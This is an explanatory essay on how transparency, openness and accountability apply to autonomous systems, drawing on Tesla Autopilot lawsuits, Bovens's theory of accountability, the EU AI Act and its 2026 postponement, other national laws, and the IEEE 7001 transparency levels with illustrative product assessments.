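# Transparency, openness and accountability in the regulation of autonomous systems

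## What transparency, openness and accountability mean for autonomous systems

Regulators, standards bodies and writers of ethics guidelines want autonomous systems, and the organisations that build and run them, to be transparent, open and accountable. An autonomous system is a physical or software system that can make decisions itself in response to inputs, with varying degrees of human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, drones, care robots, chatbots and programs that advise a bank on loans. Transparency roughly means giving people information about the system that they can use. Openness means making information public unless someone has a good reason to keep it secret. Accountability means that a person or organisation has to answer for what the system does, to somebody who can do something about it.

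Transparency, openness and accountability mean different things, and a system can have one of these qualities without the others. People often use the words interchangeably, and official texts conflate them.

### A crash in Katy, Texas

In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 over her death, after the car crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. The driver said the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

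Both accounts could be true. A driver can switch the feature on, push the pedal, and believe the software is still in control.

Each party needed different information. Before setting off, the driver needed to know what Autopilot cannot handle and how pressing the pedal affects it. The investigators needed a record of the pedal position, the speed and what the software had detected, and ideally of how the software chose what to do. A court has to understand the investigators' findings, but it also needs further evidence, because the pedal finding does not settle the family's claim that the design was defective. Judges and jurors may want to see how Tesla tested the feature, what misuse its engineers foresaw and what the company told drivers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) sorts the audiences for information in much the same way, and adds safety certifiers and bystanders.

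The woman who died was a bystander. She had no manual to read and no say in whether a car near her house steered itself. Better information for the driver might have protected her, but bystanders depend on someone else to get that information and act on it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People usually demand transparency, openness and accountability because these qualities make systems "trustworthy". *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) calls a system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and mitigate harmful ones. The paper, written by researchers in the UK's publicly funded Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, lists explainability and accountability among the things trustworthiness can depend on, alongside robustness, security and proper testing. Transparency, openness and accountability can therefore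 contribute to trustworthiness but don't guarantee it, since a well-documented car can still have bad brakes.

(Their definition of an autonomous system is narrower than the one above: a system that can act with little or no human supervision. Autopilot, which assists a driver, would sit at the edge of it. The wider definition comes from the standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, and it has the advantage of covering the systems that share control with a person, where confusion about who is in charge is most likely.)

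The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of trustworthiness goes further. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that people can demonstrate, verify and measure. A delivery drone that has never hurt anyone might pass the British researchers' test, but it fails the ISO's if its maker cannot show why it has caused no harm. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a system is safe or has avoided accidents by luck. The EU's legislators took another approach in their 2021 draft of the AI Act. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, interpret that draft as treating trustworthiness as risk management backed by legal duties.

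Trust, by contrast, is an attitude that people can gain or lose, and they can hold it for bad reasons. A lawsuit over an earlier Tesla crash illustrates this. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck on a California highway at about 70 miles an hour, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward and found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Such a name can raise people's trust in a car without changing the car itself.

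More trust is therefore not always better. Responsible Ai UK recommends "calibrated" trust, meaning that users know when to rely on a system and when to doubt it. By that standard, a warning that makes drivers trust Autopilot less may be a complete success.

### Transparency

Transparency was the most common principle in the first wave of AI ethics guidelines. A 2019 survey, which Winfield and colleagues cite, found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. There was less agreement on what the term meant.

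The EU's version appears in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of a High-Level Expert Group that the Commission had recruited. The group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Transparency and accountability are both among them; openness is not. Transparency in turn has three elements:

- Traceability: developers keep records of data and decisions, so that someone can later work out how an outcome came about.
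- Explainability: people can get an explanation of the system and its decisions, pitched at their level of knowledge.
- Communication: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and know what it can and cannot do.

In the Katy case a log of the pedal would fall under traceability, and a clear statement of Autopilot's limits under communication.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own principles a month after the expert group. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised in May 2024, sets out the purposes transparency should serve. Developers and operators should give people a general understanding of AI systems and make them aware when they are interacting with one. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should explain in plain language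 the data, factors or logic behind an output. They should also give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it.

That last purpose is important. An explanation can satisfy someone's curiosity but still be useless for contesting a decision if it leaves out the one fact that was wrong.

In 2024 the OECD also moved its text on traceability to its accountability principle. The same crash log therefore counts towards transparency under the EU group's scheme and towards accountability under the OECD's. This difference in classification matters little, but someone who compares two sets of principles under only one heading could wrongly conclude that one of them omits logging.

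Transparency has an older meaning in law. *On the path to the future*, an article about transparency in the draft AI Act, gives the word's common meaning as "openness without secrecy" and its legal meaning as insight into legislative, administrative or judicial proceedings. Article 1 of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to take decisions as openly as possible. EU authorities must also give reasons for their decisions, clear enough for a court to review them and for the person concerned to contest them. These duties apply to the authority's conduct, whatever software it used. An official who refuses an application on a program's advice must still give the applicant reasons, and the advice alone is a weak reason.

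The most workable definition of transparency for comparing systems comes from P7001, a draft standard from the IEEE, a professional engineering body that sets technical standards. It defines transparency as the transfer of honest, relevant information to a particular audience in a form that audience can use, and explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can follow. On this definition, whether a system is transparent depends on the audience. A regulator may want details of how a tool works and what data it uses, while a consumer, as *On the path to the future* points out, mostly wants to know whether the product is safe, so a technical file that satisfies the regulator may be of no use to the consumer.

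### Openness

The clearest statement of openness is in the seven principles of public life, set out in 1995 by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the British Prime Minister. Accountability is also one of the seven. The principles apply to everyone in public office, elected or appointed, and to private companies that provide public services, so they cover a firm that runs an automated system for a council.

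The principles apply even to the smallest units of government. Salehurst Parish Council's *The Seven Principles of Public Life* (2026) reprints the Committee's wording, which says that office-holders should act in an "open and transparent manner" and should withhold information from the public only for "clear and lawful reasons". The second requirement matters more because it makes the official justify withholding a document, rather than making the citizen justify asking for it.

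The phrase "open and transparent" combines two different properties. Information is open if it is available by default, and transparent if a given audience can understand it. A council that posts the full source code of its benefits software online is being open, but an applicant who has just lost a payment will learn nothing from the code. A care robot that answers the question "why did you do that?" in plain speech, an example that Winfield and colleagues use, is transparent to the person it looks after even if its maker publishes nothing. Neither example provides accountability, which requires someone to answer for mistakes.

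A weakness of transparency is that someone, usually the system's maker, has to choose an audience and decide what it needs. Openness partly corrects this because information published by default also reaches people the maker did not have in mind, such as a journalist or an engineer at a rival firm, who may look for exactly what the maker would rather leave out. The Committee judged in 2020 that AI put openness under particular strain because the public knew little about the government's use of it.

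### Accountability

Accountability began as bookkeeping. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) follows others in tracing it to 1085, when William I of England made landholders give a count of what they possessed. Today, those in authority account to citizens instead. The word is also now used very loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review by Kaba of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of it.

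Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is the body the actor answers to, such as a court, a regulator, parliament or sometimes the press. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can then ask questions, including whether the information is adequate, and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that a sanction must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information when it suits them. This seems right for autonomous systems, whose makers publish a great deal voluntarily. But he deliberately chooses the softer word "consequences". In many countries an ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress. Having to explain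 oneself in front of television cameras can also be a consequence.

Transparency is not accountability under this definition, because it gives forums the information they need but does not require any particular forum to examine it. Public consultation is not accountability either, because it happens before a decision and accountability concerns past conduct.

Bovens also describes two practical difficulties, both of which the Katy crash illustrates. In the problem of many eyes, an actor faces several forums that apply different criteria. The NTSB wants to know why the crash happened, while the court has to decide whether anyone is liable. In the problem of many hands, so many people contributed to an outcome that a forum cannot easily tell who should answer for it. The family dealt with this by suing both the driver and the manufacturer. Suing everyone involved is harder when a system combines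 datasets and software from a dozen suppliers.

The EU expert group describes accountability quite differently, in terms of auditability, the reporting of negative impacts, the handling of trade-offs between requirements, and redress for people who suffer harm. Much of this matches Bovens's account. An auditable system gives a forum something to examine, a documented trade-off is a kind of justification, and redress is a consequence seen from the victim's side. But the list includes no forum with the power to summon anyone. *On the path to the future* recounts that when stakeholders asked what would happen to developers who ignored the draft guidelines, the Commission replied that following them was purely voluntary. The OECD's accountability principle has the same gap. It calls for traceability so that developers and operators can respond to inquiries, but it doesn't specify who should make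 those inquiries, and OECD recommendations are not legally binding.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard of good behaviour, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The expert group mostly described the virtue, which a company could display in full without ever having to answer hostile questions.

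In Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor is a person or an organisation, so strictly speaking the maker, operator or user of a car or chatbot is accountable, not the machine itself. Cranefield and Oren want to extend the idea to software agents, and ask what these would need to account for their conduct to other agents or to people, and to accept corrections in return. That might improve how such agents work together, but the people behind them would still have to answer when someone gets hurt.

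### From information to consequence

Accountability comes after the fact, and a forum can start only after several earlier steps. Somebody has to produce the information, and it has to reach a person who wants it and can understand it. Somebody then has to use it to question the actor before any consequence can follow. Transparency covers the steps up to understanding, openness lets the information reach more people, and accountability covers the questioning and its consequences.

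The sequence can fail at any point. If a car doesn't record pedal use, investigators have little beyond the driver's word. If a record exists, whoever holds it may withhold it. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) describes crash data that Tesla tried to keep from the court in another fatal Autopilot case, in which a jury found the company partly liable. Disclosed information can also mislead. Responsible AI UK warns that the explanations large language models give do not necessarily clarify why the models behave as they do.

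The brother and the other plaintiffs in the fire truck case had got their questions before a judge, who ruled that some of Elon Musk's public statements could support their claims. Tesla then settled in September 2026, just before a jury could weigh in, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). The case brought a fair amount of accountability but very little openness. Tesla had to answer in court, up to a point, and the plaintiffs presumably got something for it. But no jury passed judgement, and because the terms are confidential, as 凤凰网 reported, other Autopilot drivers cannot find out what the settlement cost Tesla or whether the company promised to change anything.

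Accountability can sometimes work even when a step is missing. Bovens mentions school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK, who put their reports on the internet. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public. Perhaps the chance that somebody would read a report and complain was enough. However, an inspectorate also oversaw those head teachers, and the maker of a care robot or a chatbot may not have similar oversight.

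## Which laws and standards require them

No law requires transparency, openness and accountability for every autonomous system. A driverless car, a program that sorts job applications and a chatbot can fall under different rules in the same country. Some widely used texts on trustworthy AI are not legally binding. The table shows the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026. In EU law, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority.

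| Instrument | Systems covered | Who owes the duty | To whom | Quality served | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Sensitive uses such as hiring and credit; AI safety parts of products such as lifts | Providers and deployers | Authorities, deployers, affected people, partly the public | All three | Apply from 2 December 2027 (uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) |
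| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Chatbots, generators of synthetic content | Providers and deployers | Users and audiences | Transparency | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that underlie many other systems | Model providers | EU AI Office, firms that build on the model, partly the public | All three | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
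| Council of Europe AI convention | Public-sector AI; private AI in a manner each state chooses | States | Other member states of the convention | Transparency, accountability | Open for signature since September 2024; binds states that ratify it |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Vehicles that do all the driving | Manufacturers | Vehicle authorities | Transparency, accountability | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
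| UK general law | Any system that existing law happens to reach | Often the deployer | Existing regulators and courts | Accountability, in patches | In force; no general AI statute |
| California frontier AI law | The largest AI models | Their developers | The public and a state office | Openness, accountability | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas AI law | Government AI that deals with the public; some harmful uses | State agencies, developers, deployers | The public and the attorney general | Transparency, accountability | In force since January 2026 |
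| US federal framework | The most capable models | Developers, voluntarily | Federal government | Transparency towards government | Voluntary; three major bills pending |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Generative and "high-impact" AI | AI businesses | Users and a ministry | Transparency, accountability | In force since January 2026 |
| US NIST framework | Any AI system | Nobody | Whomever the organisation chooses | Transparency, accountability | Voluntary since 2023 |

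### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act is the most detailed of these instruments. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, and the European Commission describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A third level covers chatbots and synthetic content, where people need to know that a machine is involved. For everything else, such as spam filters, the Act adds no rules. (The levels can overlap. A chatbot that screens job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.)

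A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as exam scoring, recruitment and border control. Annex I lists product safety laws. An AI system used as a safety component of a product covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs an independent check before sale.

The provider of an Annex III system can itself conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider is then exempt from the duties for high-risk systems, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing that registration in 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council refused and settled for a simpler procedure.

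Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring program. The software company, as provider, has to assess risks, check the quality of its data, build in logging, write technical documentation and tell the bank how the program works. The bank, as deployer, has to put a person in charge of oversight and monitor how the program performs. Little of this information goes directly to the loan applicant, since the technical documentation is for the authorities and the instructions are for the bank.

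National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, enforce most of the Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, that other companies build on. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, it is also solely responsible for overseeing most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to open a system to inspection, enter its premises and question its staff. It must publish its non-compliance decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. With these powers, the AI Office fully meets Bovens's definition of a forum.

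Outsiders have a weaker position. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the relevant authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand documents created under the Act. Since July they have had to send these requests through the market surveillance authority, but they can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it.

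The maximum fines, which The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101* sets out, depend on the offence:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. Since July, the lower figure has also applied to somewhat larger "mid-cap" firms, except in fines for banned practices. Providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

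Oddly, the maximum penalty for misleading an inspector is lower than for most of the breaches an inspector might be looking for. The AI Office can narrow that gap by imposing daily penalties on a company that resists an inspection or gives incomplete answers during one, but a company with something serious to hide may still be tempted to mislead inspectors because the penalty could be smaller.

### The 2026 delay

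The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, although providers of older content generators got four more months to mark their output. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, in force since 2 December, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The EU now enforces its bans, its notice requirements and its rules for general-purpose models, but the main duties on logging, documentation and human oversight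 are still a year or more away.

The legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of standards. The Act's requirements are broad, and technical standards translate them into things an engineer can do and check. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without one, the provider has to make its own case, and authorities in different countries may judge that case differently. Many countries had also been slow to set up those authorities. The legislators argued in the Omnibus's preamble that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason.

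The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, which missed the April 2025 deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. Most of the work was still unfinished on both dates.

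To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip its final formal vote if the consultation before it went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version. The first result, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider should organise itself to meet the Act, but doesn't settle how to manage the risks of a particular system. A draft standard on that subject, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), only went out for consultation in May 2026. A cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication for January 2027.

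One objection to the delay is that it went further than the missing standards could justify. Harmonised standards are optional, and some of the postponed duties hardly need them. A company can keep a log, write honest instructions and name a person to supervise a system without waiting for a standard. The case for waiting seems much stronger for requirements such as accuracy and robustness, where a provider may not know what level an authority will accept.

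The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, so a recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. How much the exemption matters depends on how often providers redesign their products and how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

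The other objection is that the Act is too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the EU is overregulating and that postponing the excessive requirements for high-risk systems leaves them in place.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Providers can now plan, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start before the standards are ready unless the legislators grant another delay.

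The drafting of these standards has also raised transparency concerns. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* reports a civil society organisation's complaint that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and on 27 November 2026 asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters here because every authority in the EU presumes that a company following the standard complies with the law unless shown otherwise, so the people who write the standard have a large influence on what the law requires in practice.

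### Cars, drones and robots

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to driverless cars. Cars and drones fall under Section B of Annex I, so they are governed by sector law and only a handful of the Act's articles apply to them. The EU intends to add matching requirements to each sector's own rules.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, including factory robots, into Section B, because a robot maker could have faced two sets of safety rules for the same component. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover the maker's duties on risk management, documentation, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Commission doesn't have to carry over the Act's separate duties for deployers, such as the factory that runs the robot. A care robot could fall under either section, because medical devices remain in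 Section A.

For cars, the most important new text is the first global regulation of fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the driving system. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road. Each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data for oversight. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the regulation was expected to enter into force about a month after adoption.

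These duties give vehicle authorities a lot of information but give everyone else rather little. The regulation covers only systems that handle all of the driving, so it would not cover a Tesla on Autopilot like the one in the Katy crash. UN News counts the United States and China among the regulation's supporters, but neither belongs to the 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Their support does not by itself oblige manufacturers there to comply.

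### Britain, the United States and South Korea

The UK has a statute for driverless cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators to apply existing data protection, discrimination and sector-specific rules. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined this approach over ten hearings and found it inadequate. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the committee's report, describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them.

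The committee's sharpest criticism is that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a fault. A council that buys a flawed program may have to answer for it without having seen how it was built. The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and duties on whoever is best able to prevent harm. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

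The United States has no general federal AI statute, but some states have passed their own AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with exceptional amounts of computing power. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious incidents to a state emergency office, but the public can't obtain those reports under California's records law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so people who aren't told can complain but can't sue.

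At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It is unclear how voluntary this is. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Federal officials may therefore learn a great deal about a model without the public being able to find out how the testing works.

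*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, whereas Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable to third parties for unintended model behavior, which is close to the shift of responsibility the British committee wants.

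South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has similar requirements to the EU's law but lighter penalties. Businesses must tell users in advance about generative AI and about "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring, lending and transport. For high-impact systems they must also manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep documents and prepare to explain results as far as is technically feasible. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that fails to prepare its explanations faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the failure.

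### Same words, different recipients

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a Framework Convention on AI with one article on transparency and another on accountability, both of which place duties on states. A government that ratifies the convention must apply it to its own authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. It then reports to a conference of the member states. The convention requires governments to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, but it gives those people no international court to go to if a government fails to do so.

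The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI. It describes transparency as the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who interact with it. Organisations that use the framework work through four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and nobody checks their work or holds them to account under it. Legislation can still give it legal weight. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a comparable framework.

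The AI Act's article on transparency for high-risk systems mostly covers what providers tell deployers. California's version covers disclosure to the public, and the federal framework's covers disclosure to the government. A developer could satisfy any one of these transparency provisions while telling the other audiences nothing.

If a program rejects someone's job application, their options for complaint depend on which rules apply. In the EU, once the high-risk duties begin, the applicant can complain to an authority that can demand the provider's technical file and impose a fine of millions. In South Korea, the applicant can turn to a ministry that can ask similar questions but impose only a much smaller fine. In the UK, the applicant first has to find out that a program was involved, which the parliamentary committee says people often don't know, and then decide whether the problem is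 one of data protection or discrimination, because different regulators handle the two. If the employer follows only the NIST framework, the applicant can complain only to the employer.

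## Measuring transparency: the IEEE 7001 levels

The laws above mostly specify who must receive information. They give an inspector less help in deciding whether a particular car or chatbot is transparent enough. IEEE 7001-2021, the finished version of the draft standard P7001, tries to make that decision easier by dividing transparency into levels that a system either reaches or doesn't. Work on it began in December 2016, and IEEE (2022) published it in March 2022, three months after approving it. The standard is voluntary and free to download.

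Information counts as transparency under the standard only if it is honest, usable by its audience, and relevant to the causes of something the system did. It can come from the system or its designers, so both a manual and a record of why an engineer chose one sensor over another would count. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers responded to the standard, quotes a further clause against statements that are technically true but misleading. A carmaker that advertised a million miles without a crash would breach this clause if the car had driven them all on a closed track.

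IEEE is particularly interested in systems that could cause harm, including psychological and economic harm. The standard covers the data used to train a system, but not what one system reveals to another. It does not advise designers on how to make a system transparent.

### Five audiences

A system gets a separate score for each of five audiences, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A system that scores well for one audience may score poorly for another.

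- Users need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do next.
- The public and bystanders need at least to know that they are dealing with a machine. Level 1 requires a system to be hard to mistake for anything else and to identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, which may include data on people nearby.
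- Safety certifiers need evidence that the system works correctly and suits its purpose. The lowest level calls for a technical specification and documents on how the maker tested the system. Higher levels may call for source code and everything else a certifier would need to repeat the tests, including details of the training data.
- Accident investigators need a record of what happened and, ideally, of how the system made its decisions.
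- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, but they also need evidence about the company. Their levels start with certified quality management (1) and add an ethical risk assessment (2), ethical governance (3) and complete audit trails for all of these (4).

The levels for users and investigators are as follows:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
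| 0 | Little or no transparency | No transparency |
| 1 | Accessible information, such as a manual, on how the system works and behaves in different situations | A device that records the system's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the system's physical actions |
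| 3 | A function that briefly explains what the system has just done | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that briefly explains what the system would do in a given situation | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

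The user levels come from the August 2021 draft used by Schor and colleagues, who found no significant changes in the published version that affected their study. The investigator levels come from Winfield and colleagues' abridged version for robots. The published standard has to fit every kind of autonomous system, so its wording may differ in detail. The abridged version did not define level 5 for users.

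The investigator levels are cumulative, so a system at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3. This is because a log can't explain a decision that it doesn't contain. The user levels are alternatives. A designer can replace the manual with a simulation, or give a robot that has neither a button that makes it explain its last action. An assessor therefore lists every user level that a system reaches, but needs only one number for the investigator levels. User level 4 is not necessarily better than level 1, especially for a user who mainly needs to know how to switch the robot off.

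For each level, the assessor decides whether the required feature can be shown to be present. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system of 2021 would already have, and deliberately set some of the higher levels beyond what engineers could then build. Level 3 for investigators was out of reach for most robots because there was no standard log format for robots in general, although there was one for cars. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open format for robots that interact with people. It has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but because this field is optional, a robot could follow the format and still miss level 3.

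### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

The standard has two uses. A System Transparency Assessment scores an existing system. A System Transparency Specification, written before or during design, sets the levels a new system must reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with an invented product.

RoboTED is a robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an online chatbot. An earlier ethical risk assessment identified dangers ranging from overheating batteries to a child believing that the bear cares about them. The bear kept no log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate, so the transparency assessment assumes that the maker has added one.

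The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, who can see its toy safety certificate and how the maker validated the bear, and level 2 for investigators because of the new log. It also reaches level 2 for lawyers because of the ethical risk assessment.

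The score for the public seems generous. Level 1 requires an announcement at the start of any interaction, but the bear makes its announcement when it wakes up, so a friend who arrives later will miss it. The score for investigators is fair, but level 2 is not much use for a talking toy. If the bear told a child something harmful, the log should show what the child said and what the bear replied, but it would not show why the chatbot chose that reply.

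The second product is a cleaning robot from nextVac, an established maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company visits them, writes a transparency specification and then drafts a product design, which it checks against an ethical risk assessment. It repeats the process until the design is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks.

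The specification requires levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, who can see where the robot's sensors are and look up what data it stores. Certifiers and investigators get level 3, which for certifiers includes a simulation of the robot. Lawyers get level 4. nextVac must also explain why it doesn't go beyond these levels. Its robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn, so the company sees no need to log reasons or to have the robot answer questions. Requiring this explanation is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because a designer who has to justify leaving out a feature may find no good reason for doing so.

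### An illustrative assessment of a driverless taxi

The taxi in this example is invented too, and its scores are only an illustration of how the levels might apply. Suppose the taxi has the following features:

- Passengers can read in an app how the car drives, and can press a button to ask why it made its last manoeuvre.
- A lit sign on the roof tells people outside that the car has no driver, but the company publishes nothing about what its cameras record.
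- The vehicle authority has the technical specification, the test results and a simulation, but no source code.
- The car records its surroundings and keeps a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands, steering and braking. The log also includes high-level decisions, but not the reasons for them, and it is in the company's own format.
- The company has certified quality management and has carried out an ethical risk assessment.

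| Audience | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac robot, as specified | Driverless taxi, illustrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The taxi logs its decisions but gets only a 2 for investigators, because level 3 also requires a standard format. The format matters because investigators who can't read a log without the company's help have to trust the company.

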